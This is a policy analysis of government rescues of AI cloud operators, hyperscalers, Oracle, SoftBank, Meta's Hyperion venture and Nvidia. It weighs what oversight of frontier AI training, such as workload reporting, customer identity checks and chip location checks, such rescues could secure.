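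This rescue would give AI labs more computing power, and sooner, than they would otherwise get. The government would therefore be paying to speed up AI development, which might be what it wants if it is competing with China, but not if it is worried about the pace of development.

A government would also find it hard to set new terms for new data centers. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, says that "customer contracts come first, and investment follows," according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). A half-finished data center may therefore already have a customer whose signed contract contains none of the government's conditions.

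### What an operator knows about its customers

A rescued operator could still be a useful source of information. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues argue that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies could secure their data centers, keep records, verify some facts about what customers do and enforce rules. A rescue contract could require the operator to check customers' identities, report their workloads and suspend service to those who break the rules.

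Identity checks are modeled on banking's "know your customer" rules, which require a bank to find out who is behind an account. A cloud operator would verify a customer's legal identity, its owners and the source of its payments, which could expose a shell company renting chips for a foreign government. The issue extends abroad, because CoreWeave has contracted for more than 1.3 gigawatts of power outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain.

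Checks of this kind add little for CoreWeave's biggest customers, because it already knows who they are. Microsoft provided about 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to the annual report as quoted in *Primary documents*, an online compilation of company disclosures. But if Microsoft uses the machines to serve its own cloud customers, CoreWeave may not know who those customers are. A useful rule would require large customers to identify anyone to whom they pass on a substantial amount of capacity.

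Workload reporting goes further, because the operator would tell the government when a customer uses enough computing power to train a frontier model. The operator can estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

Total operations = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

A cloud operator knows the number of chips and the running time from its billing records, and the peak speed from the chip's specifications. Utilization is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. If 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, they perform about 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used that figure as its threshold for reporting the training of a large model.

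The operator can calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation without knowing the utilization rate or reading the customer's data, code or model files. At 100 percent utilization, the same chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

Such a report could reach officials months before the model was finished, giving them time to ask what the lab was training, what tests it planned and how it protected the model files. The operator couldn't answer those questions itself. Two training runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities, even if the operator bills them identically.

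### Telling training from ordinary use

A popular chatbot can use tens of thousands of chips just to answer questions, which engineers call inference, so heavy computing use doesn't always mean that a customer is training a model. An operator can look for several differences between training and inference without opening the customer's files.

| What the operator can measure | Typical large training run | Typical inference |
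|---|---|---|
| How the chips work together | Thousands work on one job for weeks | Many small groups work separately |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy and regular, as chips combine their results | Mostly within each group |
| Traffic with the internet | Low once the data has loaded | A constant flow of questions and answers |
| Power use | High day and night, with brief dips | Often rises and falls with users' day |

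Heim and colleagues argue that operators could use largely non-confidential information of this kind to identify a workload's type and size. Their case is fairly convincing for a conventional training run by a customer who isn't hiding anything. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own high-scoring answers, and much of the work of producing those huge numbers of answers looks like inference. A lab might also use the same chips to answer customers' questions during the day and to train at night, when they are spare.

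A customer could try to avoid a report by splitting the work between operators or adding artificial traffic to disguise it. A lab can also change an existing model's behavior with a much smaller run that would never reach a reporting threshold.

CoreWeave may know more about customers who use its software as well as its chips. In 2026 it launched Forge, a set of tools that combines training, inference and evaluation. A company that starts a training job through an operator's tools largely reveals what it is doing, though a frontier lab with its own engineers and software may reveal much less.

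Even an accurate detection method can produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator examines 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs. If its software correctly identifies 95 percent of the training runs and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other jobs, it would flag 19 training runs and about 20 ordinary jobs. An alert would therefore be reason enough to question the customer, but too unreliable to justify switching off its machines. The rescue contract should require customers to declare large training runs in advance and the operator to check those declarations against its measurements.

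### What happens if the operator cuts off a lab

The operator's only direct power over a lab is to suspend its account. Suspension can be quick, and it stops any training run on the operator's machines. In a 2023 proposal for customer checks, Egan and Heim treated this flexibility as an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a government can't easily stop someone from using chips they already have.

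If the operator suspended a lab's access to its machines during training, the lab would usually have copies of its partly trained model and could resume elsewhere. The operator also couldn't recall a model that the lab had already moved. If the same machines were running a public service, suspending access would cut off its users as well.

CoreWeave's loans make a long suspension expensive. Even under a take-or-pay contract, a customer may owe nothing for capacity that CoreWeave withdraws at the government's request. The reserve under the DDTL 4.0 loan covers only about three months, so a longer suspension could leave the borrowing vehicle unable to pay its lenders.

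The customer might also accuse CoreWeave of breaking the contract. According to the Cape Fear article on customer contracts, a serious breach that lets a customer cancel triggers a "cash trap" in four of the newer loans, so the lenders hold the deal's cash instead of passing the surplus to the parent. A government that had just rescued CoreWeave could therefore put the company back in difficulty by using the power it had bought.

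Changing the contracts before a dispute would be safer, but the lenders have a stake in the contracts too. Under an older loan, DDTL 2.1, the repayment schedule generally stays the same even if CoreWeave agrees to a less valuable customer contract. The parent company has to make up the difference unless the lenders accept smaller payments. A rescue agreement that included a power to suspend service would need consent from the customers and the lenders, and a public fund to cover payments during a suspension. The government could avoid much of this trouble by asking only for reports, which don't interrupt anyone's service.

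### How a lab could avoid the terms

Existing contracts protect frontier labs from new terms for years. CoreWeave's long contracts run for four or five years, so if their renewal dates were evenly spread, only a fifth to a quarter would come up for renewal each year. Ordinary businesses that want a shorter commitment renew sooner, so new terms would reach them before the labs. These businesses pay more than $40 million a year for each megawatt of capacity, compared with $20 million to $25 million on the longer contracts.

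Whether a lab leaves at renewal depends on why CoreWeave needed the rescue. In November Intrator said that CoreWeave could immediately sell all its capacity to waiting buyers. If that were still true when a lab's contract ended, CoreWeave could insist on reporting because it could easily replace the lab. If CoreWeave had needed the rescue because demand collapsed, customers could choose among operators with empty data centers, and most would prefer one that didn't report them to the government.

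The operator's small share of the market is harder to overcome. CoreWeave says nine of the ten leading model developers are customers, but they may not train their largest models on its machines. OpenAI's commitment to CoreWeave of up to $22.4 billion is about 3 percent of the roughly $750 billion of computing OpenAI had agreed to buy by December 2026. The comparison is loose because the $22.4 billion figure is a year older and CoreWeave has since expanded its business with OpenAI. Even if the commitment had tripled, it would be only about 9 percent of the total.

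A lab in that position could keep ordinary work at CoreWeave and train its largest models elsewhere. CoreWeave's reports would show officials only part of the lab's activity, perhaps the least sensitive part. The reports would be more useful for spotting a new company that had nowhere else to rent, or for checking what the large labs had already declared under another rule.

### What bankruptcy would interrupt

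CoreWeave's working data centers are worth running whoever owns them. In the third quarter, the business cost roughly $1.4 billion to operate before interest, depreciation and employees' stock, estimated by subtracting adjusted EBITDA from revenue. That was less than 40 percent of revenue, so a bankrupt CoreWeave that stopped paying most creditors could probably keep the machines on if customers kept paying.

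The lenders would want that too, because switched-off chips earn no rent and Meta's filed agreement requires it to pay only for services it receives. Under DDTL 4.0, the parent's bankruptcy would trigger another cash trap, which could leave the parent short of money for the engineers who run the data centers. But those lenders depend on the same engineers, so they would have good reason to release enough cash to pay them. The lenders might later hire a different operator or sell the vehicle to one.

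Landlords could do worse in a bankruptcy. Core Scientific, which is developing data centers in five states for CoreWeave, has a 12-year contract that could bring it about $10 billion, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. A company in chapter 11 can abandon unwanted leases, and US law limits what the landlord can claim for the lost rent. A rescue that kept every lease in force would give landlords money they might otherwise lose, but it would not make any working machine more reliable.

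Unfinished data centers would be in more danger, because a new owner might not want them all. A lab that expected 50,000 chips in the spring could have to wait until autumn. If the government cared about that capacity, it could finance the completion of particular sites after the court had reduced the old debts.

The sale would also change who could see the labs' activity. If a hyperscaler that trained its own models bought CoreWeave, it might learn how much computing power its competitors were using and when. Any reporting duty in an earlier rescue loan might end with the sale unless the buyer agreed to take it on.

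The government could address both problems with a fairly small loan during the bankruptcy. Courts can rank such a loan ahead of older debts, and the lender can ask for conditions on the company's sale. In return for lending $1.4 billion, about three months of operating costs, officials could ask that any buyer report large training runs and keep customers' usage records away from its own AI researchers. Officials would still learn only about work done on the company's machines, but the old shareholders and lenders would have taken their losses first.

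## Rescuing a large cloud company or its data-center partners

A government could learn much more about frontier AI from a rescued hyperscaler than from CoreWeave. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That is about a third of the $750 billion of computing it had committed to buy by December 2026, while its CoreWeave commitment is about 3 percent. Alphabet and Meta train their own models in data centers they run. If these companies had to file the workload reports described for CoreWeave, officials would see far more of the largest training runs.

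But the large cloud companies are also the least likely to need a rescue, and a company that doesn't need the money has no reason to accept the government's terms.

### How much cash the hyperscalers have

That strength has limits. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together generated a record $542.9 billion in cash from their operations but spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, according to the Reuters analysis *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). This was the first time their capital spending had exceeded their operating cash in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

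The companies could have closed the $14 billion gap by cutting their capital spending by 3 percent. They also paid shareholders $50.6 billion in dividends and buybacks over the same months. A government could reasonably ask them to stop these payments before lending them anything.

The combined figures don't show the large differences between companies. The spending plans below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except Oracle's, which is a forecast by the rating agency S&P. The ratings are those listed in July in *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026), plus Meta's from October. The cash figures come from Reuters, S&P and Globes.

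| Company | Capital spending | Cash after investment | S&P rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $170 billion in 2026 | $18.6 billion surplus in Q3 2026 | AAA |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion in 2026 | Deficit in Q3 2026; raised $41.4 billion from debt and shares | AA+ |
| Amazon | $220 billion in 2026 | $33.5 billion deficit in Q3 2026 | AA |
| Meta | $135–145 billion in 2026 | S&P expects a $71 billion deficit in 2027 | AA−, negative outlook |
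| Oracle | $95 billion forecast for 2027 | S&P expects a $42 billion deficit in fiscal 2027 | BBB− |

A government could offer Microsoft little, because the company can already borrow easily at low rates. In late October 2026 it sold $25 billion of bonds and received orders for about $115 billion. The longest-term bonds, due in 2066, paid 1.05 percentage points more than US government bonds. If the Treasury had lent Microsoft the $25 billion at the government's own borrowing rate, the company would have saved at most about $260 million a year, compared with a profit of $36.6 billion in a single quarter. Microsoft would have rejected any loan conditions that cost it more than it saved.

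Meta's finances look weaker, though the company disputes S&P's assessment. It can still raise money from investors without giving up control. Its plan to raise up to $97.5 billion includes as much as $60 billion from future sales of nonvoting shares, which would leave Mark Zuckerberg's voting power intact. A government that offered Meta money in return for a veto over its models would be competing with investors willing to buy those shares.

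A severe AI slump would hurt all four hyperscalers. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the third quarter, about 11 percent of its revenue and more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. Even if all of that had been profit, Microsoft would have made a profit of more than $26 billion without it.

Amazon and Alphabet could also sell their investments in Anthropic, but those would lose value in the same slump. S&P thinks Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare data centers for their own work if outside demand fell. It also expects OpenAI's collapse would badly damage their balance sheets, according to 董, in *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. That damage could still leave them far from bankruptcy, because they would keep their income from advertising, shopping and office software.

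If a large cloud company did need public money, a rescue would mainly benefit its shareholders and bondholders, and the chipmakers and builders that supply it. The government could ask for a lot in return. A rescued Alphabet could promise to let government testers examine its models before release, and it could keep that promise without any other company's consent. But Alphabet would probably sell assets, stop building and issue new shares long before it agreed to such a deal.

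### What cloud partners can decide at the labs

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have put large sums into the stand-alone labs, but their formal rights over those labs are limited. A government that rescued one of these companies in the hope of influencing OpenAI or Anthropic might therefore gain little influence. The information on Microsoft comes from Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), and that on Amazon and Google from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

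| Partner | Stake | What the lab has promised to spend | Formal say over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 24% of OpenAI (September 2026) | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | None disclosed; the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic (November 2026) | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | None; it has no vote, board seat or board observer |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic (November 2026) | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | None from its shares, which carry no vote |

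If the government bought shares in Amazon, Amazon would still own the Anthropic stake, which would still have no votes. The government would gain slightly more influence by taking the stake itself, perhaps as payment for a rescue. But Anthropic's nonvoting shares generally gain votes only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, and a government that had also taken control of Amazon might not count as unaffiliated.

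The shares would carry few votes even if they converted. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon owns 33.9 percent of the nonvoting class, which implies that this class makes up about 43 percent of the company. After conversion, the government would hold about 21 percent of the ordinary voting shares. Its stake, worth $161 billion at the IPO price, would carry only about 10 percent of the general vote because of the founders' special share.

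Microsoft's position at OpenAI is similar. Its 24 percent stake is worth about $300 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation, but a government that acquired all of it still couldn't appoint the directors. Microsoft also reportedly receives 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, up to a cap, under an agreement that lasts until 2030. A government that acquired the right to those payments would lose income whenever it delayed a popular model.

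When Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. A rescued Microsoft could therefore promise to keep a new OpenAI model out of its own software until government testers had examined it, but OpenAI could still release the model through ChatGPT or another cloud.

Contracts give the partners more practical influence than shares do. Amazon has agreed to lend or invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic in $5 billion installments, each dependent on a computing-capacity milestone, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to contracts filed with the prospectus and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Both conditions reward Anthropic for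 growing. A rescued Amazon could propose adding a testing milestone, but Anthropic could refuse.

Amazon would take a large risk if it tried to pressure Anthropic by withholding computers. Anthropic can't cancel its $110 billion commitment unless Amazon materially breaches the contract, but cutting off its service might well be such a breach. If Anthropic then cancelled, the government would have caused the company it rescued to lose one of its largest customers.

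Sales offer a more promising route. About 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If their contracts allowed it and all three declined to sell a new model until testers had finished with it, Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to wait. It would have much less reason if only one declined, because many customers could buy the model from another cloud or from Anthropic.

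This kind of pressure has a drawback, because the three companies also sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud providers could favor their own computing needs and learn things about its business that help them compete. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, still worries about their conflicts of interest. If a rescue required Amazon to police Anthropic, Amazon would have an official excuse to delay a competitor's product. The rescue agreement should therefore let only government testers decide whether to delay a model.

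### Oracle

Oracle is a much more plausible candidate for a rescue. About half of its $638 billion in contracted future revenue comes from OpenAI, and it has made long-term commitments for buildings and equipment to serve that customer. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle would still have to pay its own bills in full.

On October 28, 2026, Oracle promised to raise no more than $20 billion from new shares and bonds through fiscal 2030, apart from refinancing. Five days later it arranged to raise the full amount, according to Protos' *Nvidia’s bad news is even worse for Oracle*. S&P forecast a cash deficit of more than twice that amount for fiscal 2027 alone, so Oracle can keep its promise only if S&P was too pessimistic or the company finds money elsewhere, for example from customers who pay in advance. Oracle expects to take in more cash than it spends in the six months to May 2028, according to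 The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity*.

Borrowing has become more expensive for Oracle. In February, it sold bonds due in 2029 at a yield of 4.6 percent, but in November it had to offer 7 percent on bonds due the same year. Part of the increase came from higher Treasury yields. The rest came from the extra yield investors demanded over Treasuries, which rose from 0.95 to 2.40 percentage points.

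If Oracle's credit rating fell one step, from BBB− to junk, some bondholders would have to sell whether or not they expected it to default. Pension funds and insurers often face strict rules against buying junk bonds, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026) notes, and some institutions can hold only investment-grade debt. Their sales would lower the price of Oracle's bonds and make its next loan more expensive, though Oracle wouldn't owe any more on its existing bonds.

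A single downgrade might not cause most of those sales. Moody's and Fitch, the other two large agencies, rate Oracle a notch higher than S&P, although Moody's has a negative outlook. Bloomberg's widely used bond indexes take the middle of the three ratings, so a fund that tracks one of these indexes could keep its Oracle bonds after a cut by S&P alone. A fund with stricter rules might have to sell at once. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued in September that Oracle no longer deserved even its current S&P rating.

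There would probably be buyers. When Oracle sold $10 billion of bonds in November at yields typical of junk debt, investors placed orders for as much as $38 billion. This demand makes a disorderly sale less likely as long as OpenAI keeps paying, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if OpenAI stopped, because those investors were counting on its payments.

A rescue of Oracle would save its bondholders first, then its landlords and equipment suppliers. It would also help OpenAI, which would get data centers that might otherwise go unfinished. But public money can't fix the permit dispute that has left finished buildings without power at Project Jupiter, a New Mexico site that Oracle is developing for OpenAI.

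Oracle is more useful to the government than CoreWeave because of its share of OpenAI's computing. OpenAI accounts for half of Oracle's contracted revenue, or about $320 billion, which is more than 40 percent of what OpenAI has committed to spend. These figures come from different months, but Oracle's usage records would be valuable even if its share were much smaller.

The same dependence would make Oracle reluctant to impose new terms on OpenAI. If Oracle expected to earn 20 cents of profit on each dollar, a margin assumed here for illustration, the OpenAI contracts would be worth $64 billion to it. A safety condition that created a 5 percent chance of losing them would have an expected cost of $3.2 billion. A $25 billion government loan at the Treasury's own borrowing cost would save Oracle at most about $840 million a year, based on the 3.35 percentage points it paid above Treasuries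 on its longest November bonds. Oracle would accept the condition only if private loans had become far more expensive or unavailable.

The government would have more freedom to set conditions if OpenAI had already failed. Oracle would then have large, empty data centers and no OpenAI contract to protect, so a rescue agreement could set conditions for every new tenant. But labs could avoid those conditions by renting from another operator with empty buildings, just as they could if the government rescued CoreWeave.

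### SoftBank

SoftBank is exposed to OpenAI as a shareholder and as a partner in Stargate, the data-center program the two companies announced with Oracle in January 2025. It has also tried to borrow against its OpenAI shares. Lenders cut one such loan from $10 billion to $6 billion in 2026 because they had trouble valuing a private company's shares, according to the same Chinese report on Oracle's downgrade.

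A company that borrows against shares can quickly run into trouble if their price falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SoftBank pledged $20 billion of OpenAI stock for a $6 billion loan and had to keep the loan at or below 40 percent of the stock's value. If the stock fell by half, the loan would equal 60 percent of its value, and SoftBank would have to repay $2 billion or pledge another $5 billion of assets. SoftBank might sell other investments to raise the money, which would spread the losses to companies unrelated to OpenAI.

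If SoftBank needed help, it would ask the Japanese government first. SoftBank is based in Tokyo, borrows from Japan's largest banks and regularly sells bonds to ordinary Japanese savers. If it defaulted, Japanese officials would face the complaints, and they also supervise the banks that would lose money. The US government has less reason to pay, since rescuing SoftBank would largely protect foreign lenders.

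Rescuing SoftBank would give Japan very little say over OpenAI's models, even if Japan took SoftBank's shares as collateral. If SoftBank used the public money to keep its funding promises to OpenAI, Japanese taxpayers would be paying for an American lab's expansion. Japan could get more for its money by asking OpenAI for early access to new models in return for allowing this. OpenAI might agree if it badly needed the cash.

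### Meta's Hyperion project

Meta is building a data-center campus called Hyperion in Louisiana, and Morgan Stanley and Blue Owl helped it raise about $30 billion for that site alone. Under the terms Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the joint venture that holds the site, and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings, and the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash. Bond investors, including the asset manager Pimco, supplied much of the rest of the money through Blue Owl's side of the deal.

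Meta manages the construction and will rent the whole campus when it is ready. The leases have an initial term of four years, and Meta can extend them. Four years of rent couldn't repay debt on this scale, so Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the difference. The arrangement fits the BIS's description of shadow borrowing.

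Because of the guarantee, a rescue could benefit Meta rather than the venture's investors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Meta has guaranteed the site will be worth $25 billion and leaves when a buyer would pay only $15 billion. Meta then owes the venture $10 billion. If the government bought the site for $22 billion to prevent a fire sale, Meta would owe only $3 billion. Blue Owl's funds and the bondholders would have $25 billion in either case, so Meta would get the whole benefit of the extra $7 billion the government paid.

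If Meta couldn't pay, the same purchase would help the bondholders first and then the site's owners. A government should therefore collect on Meta's guarantee before spending anything on the building. It should also insist on a price close to what a private buyer would offer.

Owning the site would give the government the powers of a landlord. It could inspect the buildings and sell them, but it couldn't tell Meta what to train there. It couldn't add safety terms at each four-year renewal either, because the option to renew belongs to Meta. The government could add new conditions only to the next tenant's lease, after Meta had left, and by then Meta would be training its models somewhere else.

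## Rescuing a chipmaker

Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies discussed so far and is one of the least likely to need public money. It made a profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is more than CoreWeave's debt. But Nvidia has promised to pay some of its customers' bills if they can't, so it would lose money as well as sales if companies elsewhere in the industry failed. A government that rescued Nvidia could gain a lot of influence over who gets AI chips and where they go, but very little over how labs test or release their models.

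### How Nvidia came to guarantee its customers' bills

A cloud operator needs a building with electricity before it can install any chips, but landlords hesitate to build for a tenant with weak credit. Nvidia sells more chips when developers finish more buildings, so it guarantees some operators' leases and pays the landlord if the operator defaults. In its filing for the quarter ended July 26, 2026, Nvidia reported guaranteeing up to $3.5 billion of data-center leases. Its exposure shrinks as the operators pay their rent over five to seven years, and they have set aside $712 million to cover part of it.

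Nvidia also promises to rent computing power that operators can't sell. CoreWeave disclosed the best-known promise in September 2025. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave's other customers don't take, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. By July 2026, Nvidia's commitments under its agreements with AI cloud operators came to $36 billion. An operator can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes. The promises therefore cost Nvidia little when computing power is scarce, but in a slump many operators would require Nvidia to rent their unsold capacity at the same time.

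Nvidia also owns shares in its customers, including CoreWeave and Nebius. At the end of July it held $47.7 billion of shares in public companies, $47.9 billion in other companies, most of them private, and $3.3 billion in firms that finance AI infrastructure. Gains on shares made up about 17 percent of its pretax profit in the first half of its fiscal year, and a fall in AI valuations would reverse some of those gains.

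The largest guarantee is for OpenAI. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, is building a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which OpenAI has agreed to rent for 20 years. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Nvidia was considering a $250 billion backstop for the site. The agreement Nvidia signed in August covers nine buildings and caps the guarantee at $105 billion. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts of capacity beyond the first 4.25.

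In return, the campus will use Nvidia's AI equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia backed OpenAI with up to $105 billion of its credit, and the published terms give Nvidia sales but no say over OpenAI's models. A government that took over Nvidia's side of the agreement would inherit the same terms.

### What the reported totals include

Press accounts give several totals for Nvidia's promises because they count different things on different dates.

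| Total | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $105 billion | August 2026 | The cap on the Ohio guarantees |
| $108.5 billion | July 26, 2026, plus the August agreement | The Ohio guarantees and $3.5 billion for cloud operators' leases |
| $118 billion | October 25, 2026 | The maximum under all guarantees, including Ohio |
| $164.5 billion | July 26, 2026, plus the August agreement | The $108.5 billion, $36 billion of AI cloud agreements and $20 billion of leases that Nvidia expects to pass to other companies |
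| About $530 billion | July 26, 2026, plus the August agreement | The $164.5 billion and $366 billion of ordinary commitments, mostly for supplies |

Nvidia lists the parts of the $164.5 billion total separately, and adding them gives a fair idea of how much support it has promised the rest of the industry. The $118 billion figure is newer but leaves out the cloud agreements and the leases. Guarantees outside Ohio grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion between the two dates.

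The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* is misleading, because only about a fifth of that sum consists of guarantees. More than half is for memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies that Nvidia needs for its own products.

These figures are also maximums. Nvidia said in November that it had never made a payment under its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026).

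### How a lab's default would reach Nvidia

*Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes what would happen in Ohio if OpenAI became insolvent and stopped paying rent. Nvidia could take over the lease, ask SB Energy to find another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It would generally owe the difference between the guaranteed value of the lease and whatever SB Energy recovered from a new tenant or a buyer. Nvidia's guarantee works much like Meta's at Hyperion, except that Nvidia is covering another company's lease.

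OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but that promise may be worth very little if OpenAI is insolvent. Rescuing OpenAI would spare Nvidia this loss, so the government should ask Nvidia to contribute.

The exact scope of the guarantee is less clear. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) says it protects the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent, but Nvidia's filing refers to defined portions of lease and power payments. Either way, Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted. The cost would probably be highest in an industry-wide slump, when few other tenants would want the buildings.

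*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) found that the guarantee for the first building lets the landlord sell the building but keep the right to Nvidia's payments. If the landlord did this, public money that helped Nvidia honor the guarantee would go to the former owner, and the new owner and its bank would be left with an empty building.

If OpenAI defaulted in 2027, the Ohio guarantees would cost Nvidia nothing, because each takes effect only when its building is ready for service. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts on January 31, 2028. But cloud companies that had bought chips for OpenAI would cancel or delay orders, and some might not pay for chips they had already received. Nvidia's customers owed it $81 billion in late October. Operators with idle machines would ask Nvidia to rent them, and its stakes in AI companies would lose value.

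Nvidia could absorb a great deal of this. Even $118 billion is less than it would earn in two quarters at its recent rate, and it would owe the money over many years. Its orders from suppliers are a bigger danger. By October it had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies, including $203 billion, or about $51 billion a quarter, in the fiscal year that begins in February 2027. If Nvidia's quarterly revenue fell by half, to $58 billion, these purchases alone could take almost 90 percent of it. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some orders, but in a severe slump it might still have to pay for components it couldn't use.

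A rescue in those circumstances would mostly benefit Nvidia's suppliers, several of them in South Korea and Taiwan, and the investors who hold its $33 billion of bonds. Before stepping in, Washington could reasonably ask the suppliers to accept smaller or later orders.

### Why private support may come first

A struggling cloud operator would probably ask Nvidia for help before it asked the government. Nvidia already knows the operator's business and can decide quickly. In August 2026 it also joined six financial institutions to set up lending programs that aim to raise more than $500 billion in outside money for AI infrastructure, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Backs OpenAI’s Ohio Data Centre*.

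Nvidia's help raises O, the value of the operator's best alternative to a rescue, in the condition R − C ≥ O. In return, Nvidia typically wants the operator to keep using its chips, which the operator usually planned to do anyway. A government loan that required customers to report their training runs would look burdensome by comparison, so the government may get such terms only after Nvidia has refused to help.

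Colette Kress, while interim chief executive, said that Nvidia would prioritize land, power and buildings when considering new financing deals, but that each deal would need close examination. Jensen Huang, who has since returned, had defended the practice by saying that Nvidia was financing genuine demand. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's and Nebius's shares surged on news of his return. Investors evidently thought that Nvidia was more likely to keep supporting neoclouds under him, though they may also have been relieved that the industry's main supplier had a settled leader.

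Private support can replace a public rescue if the trouble is temporary. For example, an operator that loses one customer may need Nvidia to rent its machines for only six months. If demand has fallen permanently, the same support only delays the need for a rescue and moves more of the losses to Nvidia. When Nvidia stops paying, many operators could need help in the same month.

### What a government could ask of a chipmaker

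During a shortage, Nvidia has to decide which customers get chips first. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described himself and Elon Musk in 2024 as "begging Jensen for GPUs". A rescue agreement could let officials approve Nvidia's largest customers or reserve some of its output for universities and public agencies. Officials could also send more chips to a lab they favored, but that would give its competitors good reason to suspect political bias.

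Nvidia already keeps a list of companies it won't supply. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, added the Singapore company Megaspeed in June 2025, according to testimony reported in Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. A government could ask to see the list, learn why Nvidia put each company on it, and add names.

Officials might also want chips to prove where they are. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for this purpose. One method uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

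Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. Smugglers could also keep a chip offline or try to copy its key, so the rule would have to make repeated failures to reply a reason for an inspection.

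Chips could also report how they were used, such as how many had worked together and for how long, much as a cloud operator could. A reporting rule for Nvidia would cover far more machines than one for CoreWeave, including those in data centers that labs run themselves. It would also be harder for Nvidia and its customers to accept. Nvidia has publicly opposed secret access and remote shutdown features in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them, and foreign customers might not want hardware that reports to Washington.

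| Rescue term | What officials could decide or learn | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of large customers | Which companies get scarce chips | What those companies' own customers do |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it over the internet |
| Usage reports | How many chips worked together, and for how long | What the resulting model can do, or how the lab tested it |

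Remote use is already a concern. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chips used this way could still pass a location check.

A lab that gets fewer chips will usually train smaller models or train them later. But a lab with plenty of chips could skip a safety test without Nvidia knowing, and Nvidia couldn't stop a release, because the lab would already have the machines it needed. A lab could also use chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains its models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon along with Nvidia's. If Nvidia sold only to labs that accepted government testing, the condition would have little effect on Google.

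### The government's stake in Intel

Intel, which designs and manufactures processors, lost $18.8 billion in 2024. On August 22, 2025, it announced that the US government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in all, for a 9.9 percent stake. The shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the government got a discount of about 17 percent.

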